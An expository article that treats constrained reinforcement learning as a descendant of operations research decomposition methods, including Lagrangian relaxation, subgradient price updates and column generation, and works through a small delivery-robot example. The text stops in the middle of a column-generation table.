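# Operations research decomposition methods as precedents for constrained AI training

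## What do constrained training and operations research problems have in common?

Operations research is the branch of applied mathematics that deals with decisions under limits, such as how to route trucks with a fixed number of drivers or which products to stock on a fixed budget. Many of its problems are too large to solve all at once. Since the 1950s, operations researchers have handled them by decomposition, which means splitting a problem into parts that are easy to solve and coordinating the parts until their solutions fit together. AI developers now face similar problems when they want a system to do its task well while keeping some measure of harm, such as collisions or dangerous answers, below a limit. Standard training methods maximize a single number and don't include a limit on a second one. Several of the methods that add such a limit are decomposition methods, sometimes under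 another name.

### Policies, costs and limits

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. At each step the system is in some state, takes an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. This setup is called a Markov decision process. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state, and a neural policy is one computed by a neural network. Solving a Markov decision process means finding the policy with the highest expected reward, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

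A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds a second tally. Every action now has a cost as well as a reward, and the expected total cost of the policy has to stay within a limit $d$. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, gave the standard treatment. The problem is

$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ and $J_c(\pi)$ are the expected discounted reward and cost of policy π. There can be several costs, each with its own limit.

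*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) shows how a safety rule can be written as a cost, using the example of a controller that must keep a temperature below a maximum. The cost function gives a high penalty whenever the next state falls in the overheated region and little or no penalty otherwise, and the constraint caps the expected sum of these penalties. According to the survey, this gives only a statistical guarantee of safety. The cap applies to the average over many runs, so a single run can overheat badly if enough others stay cool.

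### Three policies and a coin

In a made-up example small enough to solve by hand, a delivery robot earns reward for speed and incurs cost for near misses. It has three policies to choose from, and the limit on expected cost is 4.

| Policy | Expected reward | Expected cost | Within the limit of 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Middle | 4 | 4 | yes |
| Fast | 10 | 8 | no |

The best single policy within the limit is Middle, with reward 4. The robot can get a higher expected reward by tossing a fair coin before it sets out, then following Safe for the whole run on heads or Fast on tails. The expected reward is half of 0 plus half of 10, or 5, and the expected cost is half of 0 plus half of 8, or 4, which is still within the limit. A policy that picks one of several policies at random at the start and follows it throughout is called a mixture policy.

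A graph with cost on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical shows the reason. Safe is at the origin, Fast is at cost 8 and reward 10, and mixtures of the two form the straight line between them. At cost 4, that line reaches reward 5, one unit above Middle. Mixtures of all three policies fill a triangle with Middle as its lower corner. The limit is a vertical line at cost 4, and the best mixture is the highest point of the triangle on or to the left of it. Moving the limit would not bring Middle into the best mixture, because at every cost between 0 and 8, the line from Safe to Fast lies above any mixture that includes Middle.

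The obvious objection to the coin is that half of the runs use Fast, which has an expected cost of 8, twice the limit. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post that explains the theory, adds that randomisation is hard to justify where somebody has to account for individual decisions, as in autonomous driving. But the post also shows that the best deterministic policy can fall short by as much as the difference between the best and the worst policy.

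Deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is also NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof in the blog post uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks for a round trip through a network that visits every node exactly once. The actions are moves between nodes, and the traveller receives one unit of reward each time it leaves home. Two constraints force the discounted total reward to equal the value it would have if the traveller came home every $N$ steps, where $N$ is the number of nodes. A deterministic policy that meets both constraints has to visit each node once before it returns, so a fast method for finding such policies would also find Hamiltonian cycles quickly.

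### The linear program underneath

A real problem has far too many policies to list in a table. The occupancy measure makes the list unnecessary. It is the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state $s$ and takes each action $a$ there:

$$\nu(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, \Pr(s_t = s,\; a_t = a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the frequencies add up to 1. If $J_r$ and $J_c$ include the same factor, expected reward is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of reward times frequency, and expected cost is the same sum with cost in place of reward. Both are linear in ν, however complicated the policy is.

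Not every table of frequencies belongs to some policy. The frequencies must balance: a policy can be in a state only as often as runs start there or arrive there from elsewhere. Chen, Dong and Wang (2021), in *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, take from Altman the result that this balance, together with non-negative frequencies, is all that is necessary. With $\mu_0$ for the distribution of starting states and $P$ for the transition probabilities, the CMDP becomes

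$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{\nu \ge 0}\quad & \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,\nu(s,a) \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_a \nu(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\nu(s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s', \\
& \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,\nu(s,a) \le d .
\end{aligned}
$$

This is a linear program, which has a linear objective and linear constraints, and is the oldest and best understood kind of problem in operations research. The safety limit is one of the constraints. A solution $\nu$ gives a policy that takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\nu(s,a) / \sum_{a'} \nu(s,a')$.

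Choosing between policies at random at the start of a run averages their occupancy measures, which is why the picture with the triangle works. Averaging the action probabilities is a different operation, and Chen and colleagues warn against confusing the two. Suppose a robot meets two doors in a row and at each can go through or give up, which ends the run. Policy A goes through both doors and policy B always gives up. An even mixture of the two policies gets through the second door half of the time. A robot that averages the action probabilities tosses a coin at each door, so it gets through the second only a quarter of the time. To match the mixture, the division rule has the robot toss a coin at the first door and always go through the second, because only runs of A reach the second door. The same rule converts any mixture into an equivalent policy that randomises at each step. Denardo,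 Feinberg and Rothblum studied the opposite conversion, splitting a randomised policy into a mixture of non-randomised ones.

When a problem has one cost limit, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state. The lecture notes *Linear programming formulation* give the property of linear programs behind this result, which is that a corner of the feasible region has at most as many positive entries as the program has constraints. Without the cost limit, a problem with $n$ states has $n$ balance equations. If a run can start in any state, each state needs at least one positive entry, so at a corner each state has exactly one and the policy is deterministic. Some corner is always optimal. The cost limit adds one constraint, which allows one more positive entry, so at most one state has two positive entries at a corner.

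In the classical result, a mixture needs at most one more deterministic policy than there are constraints. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) tightens this bound for problems with long-run average costs by counting only the independent constraints among those that bind at the optimum. Safe and Fast are consistent with the bound, since they are two policies for one constraint. A developer with three safety limits would need to keep at most four policies.

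The constraint also removes a property of ordinary Markov decision processes, that one policy is best from every starting state. The blog post gives an example with two states, left and right, in which only the next step counts. Moving from left to right earns 1 unit of reward but loses 1 unit of a second quantity, whose expected value must not fall below zero. Staying on the right earns 1 unit of each, and staying on the left earns nothing. If three runs in four start on the left, the best policy stays there with probability 2/3 and has an expected reward of 0.5, twice that of the only deterministic policy that meets the constraint. If nine runs in ten start on the left, the best policy stays there with probability 8/9. A policy that is optimal for one distribution of starting states can therefore violate the constraint on another.

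### Duality and room to spare

Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program with one variable for each constraint of the first. Any feasible values of these variables give a bound on the first program's optimal value, and if the first program has an optimum, the best of these bounds equals that value.

In the robot example, a multiplier, or price per unit of cost, can be used to prove that the coin toss is optimal. With a multiplier of 1.25, the weighted costs of Safe, Middle and Fast are 0, 5 and 10, and their rewards are 0, 4 and 10. No policy's reward exceeds its weighted cost, so no mixture's does either. A mixture within the limit has a cost of at most 4 and a weighted cost of at most 5, so its reward is also at most 5. The coin toss reaches 5, so it must be optimal, and the other mixtures don't need to be checked.

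The constraint's Lagrange multiplier, 1.25, is also the slope of the line from Safe to Fast. Raising the limit from 4 to 5 increases the best reward from 5 to 6.25. *Notes on Decomposition Methods* (Boyd, Xiao and colleagues, 2008) proves that, for convex problems in general, the multiplier on a constraint is the rate at which the optimal value changes as the limit moves.

In trained systems this slope varies a good deal between tasks, so the same tightening of a cost limit can greatly reduce reward in one task and barely change it in another. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) traces the curve of reward against cost for neural policies on eight simulated tasks. In a task where the robot has to reach a goal, the best fixed multiplier gave an average reward of 23.80 at a cost limit of 25 and only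 5.80 at a limit of 10. In a task where it has to move in a circle, the same tightening lowered the reward from 45.16 to 43.42.

The valid prices have an upper bound only if some solution meets every constraint with room to spare, a condition called strict feasibility or Slater's condition. In the example, Safe meets this condition because its cost is 0 and the limit is 4. If the limit is lowered to 0, Safe becomes the only policy that qualifies, and the best reward is 0. A price of 1.25 is still enough to prove that no policy can do better, but so is a price of 10 or a million, so an algorithm that searches for the right price has no upper limit on its search range.

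Strict feasibility puts an upper bound on the Lagrange multipliers, and Chen and colleagues give a formula for it. The formula takes any policy that meets the limits with room to spare, subtracts its reward from an optimistic estimate of the best achievable reward, and divides the result by the policy's smallest margin. With Safe as the policy and 10 as the estimate, the bound is 10/4 = 2.5, and the true multiplier is 1.25. If the limit were 0.1, the true multiplier would still be 1.25, but the bound would be 100, so the algorithm would have to search a range forty times as wide. For CMDPs with finitely many states and actions, the equality of the two programs holds even without strict feasibility, but strict feasibility adds this bound on the multipliers.

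### Decomposition

For small problems, people write down the linear program and pass it to a solver. Chen and colleagues name two obstacles in larger ones. The program has a variable for every pair of state and action, and it needs explicit transition probabilities. For a robot that steers by camera, nobody can write down either the states or the probabilities. But developers can train a policy to maximise a single reward, which puts them in the position of an operations researcher who has a fast algorithm for almost the same problem as the one they need to solve.

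If a problem falls into separate blocks, one can solve each block on its own, a case Boyd and colleagues call trivial. Decomposition is more interesting when a few constraints or variables link the blocks. *Decomposition Methods for Discrete Optimization* (Ralphs, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2013) explains two ways to remove these links. The first is to relax the linking constraints. For example, when a planner assigns tasks to machines of limited capacity, dropping the rule that each task goes to exactly one machine turns each machine into a small, separate packing problem. The second is to fix the linking variables. Once a company has decided which warehouses to open, it is easy to decide which warehouse serves which customer. In both cases, the easy problem that remains is called the subproblem. One solves it repeatedly with different inputs and feeds the results into a master problem,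 which handles the links.

Boyd and colleagues interpret the two approaches economically. When two business units share a resource, headquarters can set a price for it, let each unit do what is best for itself at that price, and adjust the price until supply meets demand. Alternatively, headquarters can allot each unit a fixed amount and shift the allotments until total cost stops falling.

Some CMDPs have this block structure. Chen and colleagues study how to stock many products under a shared budget, a joint problem whose size grows exponentially with the number of products. Once a price replaces the budget constraint, each product can be solved as a separate small problem, and the work grows only linearly with the number of products.

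Safety training usually has a single block, the policy, and one awkward constraint on it. *A Primer in Column Generation* (Desrosiers and Lübbecke, 2005) begins with the closest precedent, a routing problem. Each road in a network of six nodes has a cost and a travel time, and the task is to find the cheapest route from node 1 to node 6 that takes no more than 14 units of time. Any standard shortest-path algorithm could solve the problem without the time limit, but the limit makes it NP-hard. Three of the network's nine routes are too slow, and the cheapest of the other six costs 13.

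Allowing mixtures of routes lowers the cost to 7. The best mixture puts a weight of 0.2 on a route with cost 15 and time 10, and 0.8 on a route with cost 5 and time 15. The second route is too slow by itself, but the mixture's average time is exactly 14. Like Fast in the robot's coin toss, the second route breaks the limit but gives the mixture its low cost.

A driver cannot take a fifth of a route, so after solving the linear program, Desrosiers and Lübbecke must still search for the best whole route, which is most of the difficulty. Constrained training can stop at the linear program because a robot can choose among policies at random. In this respect it is an easier problem than the one operations researchers had to solve, unless a single deterministic policy is required.

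The other main difference is the oracle, the procedure that solves the subproblem. For the road network it is a shortest-path algorithm, which is quick and exact. In constrained training it is often a reinforcement learning run, which is slow and seldom finds the best policy. Spoor and colleagues needed about 57,000 processor-core hours for 2,480 runs on their simulated tasks, or roughly 23 core hours per run.

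Four decomposition methods recur in machine learning, and they differ mainly in what passes between the master problem and the oracle. In Lagrangian relaxation, the master problem sets a penalty per unit of the constrained quantity and adjusts it according to how far the oracle's solution is above or below the limit. Column generation also sends penalties to the oracle, but it keeps each solution the oracle returns as a column, and the master problem computes the best mixture of these columns. In Benders decomposition, the master problem proposes an allocation, and the subproblem returns a cut, a linear inequality that rules the allocation out or bounds its value. The multiplicative weights method keeps a weight on each constraint and, after every call to the oracle, multiplies it by a factor that increases with the violation.

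## How does Lagrangian relaxation turn a safety limit into a price?

Lagrangian relaxation replaces a limit with a price for exceeding it. The delivery robot's policies Safe, Middle and Fast have rewards of 0, 4 and 10 and costs of 0, 4 and 8. Its developer drops the rule that expected cost may not exceed 4, deducts λ points of reward for every unit of cost above 4, and adds λ points for every unit below. Standard reinforcement learning methods can handle the resulting problem because it has only one number to maximise. The difficult part is now finding the right λ.

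### The dual function

For a policy π and a multiplier λ ≥ 0, the Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr),$$

and the dual function is the best value that any policy reaches at that multiplier:

$$D(\lambda) = \max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda).$$

Weak duality is the fact that $D(\lambda)$ is never lower than the reward of a policy that meets the limit. The proof takes two lines. If $J_c(\pi) \le d$ and λ ≥ 0, then

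$$
\begin{aligned}
J_r(\pi) &\le J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr) && \text{because the second term adds zero or more} \\
&\le D(\lambda) && \text{because } D(\lambda) \text{ is the maximum over all policies.}
\end{aligned}
$$

The proof does not depend on the form of the reward function or the type of policy, so it holds for neural network policies as well as tabular ones.

In the example, the Lagrangian is 4λ for Safe, 4 for Middle, and 10 − 4λ for Fast. The dual function is therefore max(4λ, 4, 10 − 4λ).

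| λ | Safe | Middle | Fast | D(λ) | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 10 | Fast |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | Fast |
| 1.25 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | Safe and Fast tie |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 8 | Safe |
| 3 | 12 | 4 | −2 | 12 | Safe |

Fast scores highest at every price below 1.25, and Safe scores highest at every price above it. The dual function reaches its minimum of 5 at a price of 1.25. Middle never scores highest, because the better of the other two always scores at least 5.

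The Lagrangian of a mixture is the average of its members' Lagrangians, so it can't exceed the highest of them. The same dual function therefore bounds the best reward whether or not mixtures are allowed. If the robot may toss a coin to choose between policies, the best reward within the limit is 5 and the duality gap is zero. If it has to commit to one policy, the best reward is 4 and the gap is 1. *A Survey of Lagrangean Techniques for Discrete Optimization* (Shapiro, 1977) gives the general result that pricing a constraint is equivalent to replacing the set of solutions with its convex hull, which is the set of all their mixtures.

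### Everett's theorem and its gaps

Lagrange multipliers come from calculus, where they apply to smooth functions. Everett (1963), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, showed that they also work for arbitrary functions over any set. His main theorem is that a solution that maximises reward minus a price times cost also has the highest reward among all solutions that cost no more than it does. If another solution had a higher reward at the same or a lower cost, its reward minus the price times its cost would also be higher, so the first solution would not have been the maximum.

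The best policy at each price is therefore also the best policy for some safety limit, though perhaps not the limit the developer intended. At a price of 1 the robot uses Fast, which is the best policy for a limit of 8. At a price of 2 it uses Safe, which is the best policy for a limit of 0. A developer who trains with a fixed penalty weight likewise finds out only after training which limit the weight corresponds to.

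No price produces a policy with a cost strictly between 0 and 8. Everett called such ranges gaps. In the graph of reward against cost, a price is the slope of a straight line, and maximising the Lagrangian means raising that line as far as possible while it still touches the triangle of mixtures. At its highest, the line touches the triangle at Safe, at Fast, or along the whole edge between them. Middle lies below that edge, so the highest line never touches it.

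Everett called his method "fail-safe", meaning that it may find no solution, but any solution it finds is a true one. A letter to the editor two years later, *A Note on the "Fail-Safe" Properties of the "Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method"* (1965), objected that this property helps little in some simple problems, where every price immediately yields an answer but there seems to be no way to combine the answers into even a reasonable approximation. A robot that needs a single policy for a limit of 4 has much the same problem, since the prices yield only Safe and Fast.

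Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, agreed that for many practical problems no suitable multipliers exist, but noted that this difficulty disappears if the decision-maker may randomise. They argued that if a mixed strategy has an acceptable interpretation, the problem should have been written in terms of mixtures "in the first place." Constrained training usually allows such mixtures.

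Brooks and Geoffrion also relaxed Everett's test for having found the right price. Everett required the solution to use up every limit exactly, but they required this only for limits with a positive price. If the robot's limit were 9, the right price would be 0 and Fast would be optimal with one unit to spare. With the limit at 4 and a price of 2, Safe fails the test because it uses none of the 4 units even though the price is positive. If a policy is comfortably within its limit while the multiplier is well above zero, a developer can conclude that the price is too high or that training hasn't settled.

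### Why bounds were useful

Operations researchers mostly worked on problems where mixtures make no sense, such as the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. *The Traveling-Salesman Problem and Minimum Spanning Trees* (Held and Karp, 1970) relaxes the requirement that exactly two of the chosen roads meet at every city. This leaves a 1-tree, a tree connecting all the cities but one, plus two roads to the remaining city. The shortest 1-tree is easy to compute, but it is seldom a round trip, because some cities have three or more roads and others have only one.

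Held and Karp put a price on each city and added it to the length of every road that ends there. Since a tour uses two roads at every city, a price of 3 on one city makes every tour longer by 6 and leaves their ranking unchanged. The ranking of 1-trees does change. A high price on a crowded city pushes roads away from it, and a negative price on a dead end attracts them. Once the algorithm subtracts twice the sum of the prices, the length of the shortest 1-tree is a lower bound on the length of the best tour. (The bound is a lower one here because the salesman minimises.)

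This bound is useful even when the 1-tree breaks the constraints so badly that it looks nothing like a tour. Exact methods for such problems use branch and bound, which splits the possible solutions into groups, such as tours that use a certain road and tours that don't. If the best tour found so far has length 100 and the bound for a group is 105, the algorithm can discard the whole group without checking its tours.

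According to the University of Waterloo's *TSP Annotated Bibliography*, neither of the 1970 paper's two procedures for setting prices did well in tests. The sequel, *The traveling salesman problem and minimum spanning trees part II* (1971), introduced an efficient iterative procedure that solved every test problem, up to 64 cities. The bounds were so tight that the search trees were tiny for the time.

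Geoffrion named the method in 1974 and proved that the best Lagrangian bound is at least as tight as the bound from linear programming, which lets yes-or-no variables take fractional values. *The Lagrangian Relaxation Method for Solving Integer Programming Problems* (Fisher, 2004, a reprint of his 1981 review) explains this result. The two bounds are equal if the relaxed problem has whole-number solutions even when fractional values are allowed, as it does for 1-trees. Held and Karp's bound was therefore no tighter than the one from a linear program with about $2^n$ constraints for $n$ cities, but they could compute it without writing that program out. A multiplier does the same for a CMDP whose linear program is too large to write out.

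The choice of which constraint to relax can greatly affect how close the bound is to the optimal value. For the problem of assigning tasks to machines, Fisher reports tests of two relaxations on the same 249 problems, most of them small. Relaxing the rule that each task goes to exactly one machine gave bounds that averaged 99.8 percent of the optimal value, compared with 69.1 percent for relaxing the machines' capacities. The shortfall comes from requiring whole solutions, and it disappears when solutions can be mixed. In that case, relaxing a safety limit need not give a worse bound, even though the limit resembles a capacity.

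Fisher found that relaxed solutions rarely satisfy the original constraints, but many come close enough to repair. In his tests on 63 problems of scheduling jobs on one machine, a simple rule of thumb produced the optimal schedule for 18. Running the jobs in the order of their start times in the relaxed solution produced the optimal schedule for 21 of the other 45. Practitioners also stopped searches early and used the bound to calculate how far from optimal their best solution could be. Fisher (1985), in *An Applications Oriented Guide to Lagrangian Relaxation*, describes a Lagrangian algorithm for scheduling tank trucks that saved the gas supplier Air Products about $2 million a year.

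Such a bound would be valuable in constrained training too, since developers could use it to see how much reward a better policy could still gain. But weak duality requires the true maximum of the Lagrangian, and a reinforcement learning run gives only the best policy it found. If training at a price of 1.25 got stuck on Middle, the developer would calculate a false bound of 4, although the coin toss earns 5. Operations researchers have the same problem when they solve the subproblem by rules of thumb. Lübbecke (2010) notes in *Column Generation* that the bound isn't available in that case.

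### Finding the price

For a fixed policy, the Lagrangian is a straight line in λ with slope $d - J_c(\pi)$. The dual function follows whichever line is highest, so it is convex, with a kink wherever the best policy changes. To get closer to its minimum, one moves λ against the slope:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\bigl\{0,\; \lambda_k + \eta_k\,\bigl(J_c(\pi_k) - d\bigr)\bigr\}.$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the best policy at the current price and $\eta_k$ is a step size. The price rises when the policy's cost exceeds the limit and falls when the cost is below it, but never becomes negative. At a kink, the dual function has no single slope, so the algorithm uses the slope of any one of the tied policies. This slope is called a subgradient, and the procedure is called the subgradient method. To update the price, the method needs only the cost of the policy the oracle just returned.

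Fisher's 1985 guide shows that convergence depends on the step size. In a small integer program with 10 units of a resource, the best price is 1. At a price of 0, the relaxed solution uses 12 units, so the price has to rise. With a fixed step size of 1, the price alternates between 0 and 2 forever. If each step size is half the previous one, the price converges to 1. If each is a third of the previous one, the steps shrink too fast and the price stalls near 1/3. Convergence to the best dual value is guaranteed when the step sizes shrink to zero but their sum grows without limit. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the price converges with the halving step sizes even though they add up to only 2.

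In the robot example, the excess cost is 4 whenever Fast wins and −4 whenever Safe wins. With step sizes of 1/4, 1/8, 1/12 and so on, the price changes by 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Starting at 0, the price moves to 1, 1.5, 1.17 and 1.42, and converges to 1.25, but the policy keeps switching between Fast and Safe. Multipliers in neural training can cycle in a similar way.

The right mixture can still be recovered from the sequence. The price ends only 1.25 above where it started, while the sum of the step sizes grows without limit. The upward and downward moves must therefore nearly cancel, so Fast and Safe receive almost equal shares of the total step size. A robot that picks a past policy at random, with probability proportional to its step size, is therefore close to tossing the fair coin.

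The step size that operations researchers most often use in practice is

$$\eta_k = \theta_k\,\frac{D(\lambda_k) - R}{\bigl(J_c(\pi_k) - d\bigr)^2},$$

where $R$ is the reward of the best solution known to meet the limit and $\theta_k$ is a number between 0 and 2. They typically start with $\theta = 2$ and halve it when the bound has stopped improving for a while. For the robot, with Middle as the best known solution and $\theta = 1$, the first step from a price of 0 is 6/16, which takes the price to 1.5. The method can't recognise the best price when it gets there, except in the lucky case where the bound equals $R$, so most users simply stop after a set number of iterations.

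### The same update in reinforcement learning

The subgradient method needs the best policy at every price, which in reinforcement learning means a full training run per update. Spoor and colleagues needed about 23 processor-core hours per run, so a hundred updates would take about 2,300 core hours. Some researchers have accepted this much computation, but Chen and colleagues call it unnecessary. Their method improves the policy by a single step at each price and converges at the same rate as earlier methods that solve the whole problem every time.

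Updating the policy and the multiplier together is an older idea. In 2005 Borkar combined Lagrange multipliers with an actor-critic algorithm, in which a critic estimates how good the policy's actions are and an actor adjusts the policy accordingly. The algorithm updates the two on separate timescales, with much smaller steps for the multiplier. The multiplier is nearly constant while the policy is learning, and by the time it has changed noticeably, the policy has had time to adapt. Its updates therefore use roughly the same information as in the subgradient method.

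Reward Constrained Policy Optimization, or RCPO (Tessler and colleagues, 2018), also uses separate timescales. It subtracts the cost, multiplied by its price, from the reward at every step, so that a single critic learns the penalised total. The guarantees for both algorithms are asymptotic, so they describe where training ends up but not how long it takes. Ding, Zhang and colleagues later proved a convergence rate for a method of this type in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (2023). For policies stored as tables, the average shortfall in reward and the average violation both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ updates, so halving them takes four times as many updates.

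PPO-Lagrangian applies the idea to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in one update. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a software library for safe reinforcement learning, describes the procedure. The developer lets the current policy act for a while and records rewards and costs. One critic learns to predict reward and another learns to predict cost. From these the algorithm computes two advantages for each action, $A_r$ and $A_c$, which measure how much more reward and how much more cost the action leads to than the policy's average in that state. PPO then updates the policy with a combined advantage,

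$$A(s,a) = \frac{A_r(s,a) - \lambda\,A_c(s,a)}{1+\lambda},$$

and λ follows the subgradient rule, with the measured average cost in place of $J_c(\pi_k)$.

Suppose cutting a corner has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 1. At λ = 1 the combined advantage is 0.5, and the robot learns to cut the corner more often. At λ = 3 it is −0.25, and the robot learns to avoid it. Dividing by 1 + λ doesn't change the ranking of actions, but it keeps a large multiplier from inflating the size of the update. Because the reward and cost critics are separate, a change in λ takes effect immediately, while a critic trained on the penalised reward has to relearn its estimates first.

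In OmniSafe's example configuration, training lasts for 10 million steps in batches of 20,000, so the multiplier must reach the right value in about 500 updates. The developer must choose its starting value and learning rate by hand. According to OmniSafe, the result is sensitive to both. If they are too large, the agent may earn little reward, while smaller values may let it violate the limit. The adaptive step sizes used in operations research are hard to use here because they depend on the exact value of the dual function.

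Borkar's algorithm and RCPO are now mainly points of comparison for newer methods, but their multiplier update is still used. OmniSafe offers it as a separate module that works with PPO and five other algorithms, and it was common enough in 2025 for Spoor and colleagues to study how it behaves in practice.

### When the price never stops rising

Suppose Fast is the robot's only policy. Its cost is 8 and the limit is 4, so every update raises λ by four times the step size. If the step size is constant, λ grows without bound. The dual function is now 10 − 4λ, which has no minimum.

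A finite price is enough to prove that the limit can't be met. At λ = 3, the dual function equals −2, so by weak duality any policy within the limit would have a reward of at most −2. If the robot's rewards can't be negative, no such policy exists.

In linear programming, Farkas' lemma makes this precise. Write $w$ for the probability of using Fast and $s$ for the unused part of the limit. The robot needs non-negative numbers that satisfy

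$$w = 1, \qquad 8w + s = 4.$$

Multiplying the first equation by 8 and the second by −1, then adding them, gives $-s = 4$, which is impossible for a non-negative $s$. The lemma states that every infeasible system of this kind has such a proof, in which some weighted sum of the equations has no positive coefficient on the left and a positive number on the right. The proof still holds if both weights are multiplied by any positive number, so the weights define a direction in which the dual problem can improve forever. A multiplier that grows without end is moving in that direction.

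The proof covers only the policies on the list. If the developer adds Safe, with probability $v$ and a cost of 0, the first equation becomes $w + v = 1$ and the same weighted sum gives $8v - s = 4$. This has a solution at $v = 1/2$ and $s = 0$, which is the coin toss. Lübbecke describes a systematic way to search for such additions, called Farkas pricing, which solves the usual subproblem with the original objective set to zero. For the robot, this means looking for the policy with the lowest cost, whatever its reward. If adding that policy doesn't invalidate the proof, no other policy will, and the limit is infeasible.

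PPO-Lagrangian automatically approaches the same search as λ grows. Its combined advantage gives reward a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 99, reward has only 1 percent of the weight, so the algorithm is in effect training the policy to minimise cost.

A linear programming solver can establish that no column breaks the proof of infeasibility. But a training run that finds no safer policy may have been too short or explored too little, and λ rises the same way whether or not such a policy exists. A diverging multiplier in neural training is therefore a reason to suspect that the limit is impossible, but it doesn't prove it.

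Developers can sometimes tell the two cases apart. Ding and colleagues observe that people usually know some policy that meets the constraint with room to spare, such as a robot that barely moves. Such a policy shows that the limit is feasible and puts an upper bound on the correct price, which for Safe was 2.5. If λ has reached 50, the problem is the training, not the limit. Without a known safe policy, the developer can train one on cost alone, as in Farkas pricing. The limit is feasible if that policy meets it, and may still be feasible for a better-trained policy if it doesn't.

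If the robot has learned only Fast for the first 100 updates, with a constant step size of 0.25, λ climbs to 100. Once the robot learns Safe, λ falls by 1 per update, so the robot earns nothing for about 99 updates before Fast becomes worthwhile again.

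## How does column generation build one policy out of many?

The subgradient rule keeps no record of earlier policies, which is why λ fell so slowly after the robot learned Safe. Column generation keeps every policy it has found and recomputes λ from all of them, so with Fast and Safe on its list it would set λ to 1.25 at once. It then uses this λ to search for another policy worth adding. If an exact search finds none, the current mixture of policies is optimal.

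### Cutting paper rolls

*Selected Topics in Column Generation* (Lübbecke and Desrosiers, 2005) traces the idea to Ford and Fulkerson, who suggested in 1958 that one could solve a network flow problem without listing all its variables. In 1960, Dantzig and Wolfe developed this into a general method for linear programs. Gilmore and Gomory first put it to use in 1961, to cut narrow strips of paper from as few wide rolls as possible.

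Suppose a mill has rolls 10 feet wide and needs 30 strips of 3 feet and 20 strips of 4 feet. Each way of cutting a roll is a pattern, and each pattern is a column in a linear program that decides how many rolls to cut that way. A real mill has far too many patterns to list, so column generation starts with a few. The restricted master problem is the linear program with only the columns found so far. If one pattern gives three 3-foot strips and another gives two 4-foot strips, the mill needs to cut 10 rolls with each pattern, 20 in total.

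The dual of this small program prices a 3-foot strip at 1/3 of a roll and a 4-foot strip at 1/2. A new pattern can save paper if its strips are together worth more than one roll. The mill finds the most valuable pattern by solving a knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable set of items that fits into a limited space. The answer is two 3-foot strips and one 4-foot strip, worth 7/6 of a roll. With this pattern added, the mill needs only 17.5 rolls, 15 cut in the new pattern and 2.5 cut into pairs of 4-foot strips. The strip prices become 1/4 and 1/2, so no pattern is worth more than a roll, and the plan is optimal among all patterns, including those not in the program. Rolls come whole, so the mill needs at least 18, and rounding 2.5 up to 3 gives a plan that uses exactly 18.

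The first search already proved that 17 rolls were too few. At the first prices, the whole order was worth 20 rolls and the best pattern was worth 7/6 of a roll. Dividing all prices by 7/6 makes every pattern worth at most one roll and the order worth about 17.1 rolls, so any plan must use more than 17.

### The same steps for a policy

Dantzig-Wolfe decomposition applies when a linear program has many easy constraints and a few that make it hard. Every point in a bounded region is a mixture of the region's corners, so one can replace the original variables with weights on the corners of the region that the easy constraints define. In the linear program for a CMDP, the easy constraints are the balance equations and the hard one is the cost limit. The corners are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. The program becomes

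$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{x \ge 0}\quad & \sum_i J_r(\pi_i)\,x_i \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_i J_c(\pi_i)\,x_i \le d, \qquad \sum_i x_i = 1,
\end{aligned}
$$

where $x_i$ is the probability of choosing policy $\pi_i$ at the start of a run.

The restricted master problem contains only the policies found so far. Solving it gives a mixture and two dual prices. One is the multiplier λ on the cost limit, and the other, $w$, belongs to the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. Every policy that the mixture uses earns exactly $w$ after paying λ per unit of cost. The pricing subproblem then looks for the policy that exceeds this standard by the most:

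$$v = \max_\pi \bigl\{ J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,J_c(\pi) - w \bigr\}.$$

Since $w$ is a constant, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty of λ per unit of cost, the same problem that Lagrangian relaxation solves. If $v$ is positive, the policy enters the master problem as a new column. If $v$ is zero, no policy can improve the mixture and the method stops. Policies already in the master problem never have a positive value at its current prices, so every policy that enters is new. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so the method must end.

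Suppose the delivery robot's developer starts with Safe and Middle.

| Columns | Best mixture | Reward | λ | w | Result of pricing | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, Middle | Middle alone | 4 | any from 0 to 1 | 4 − 4λ | Fast, at 6 − 4λ | 10 − 4λ |
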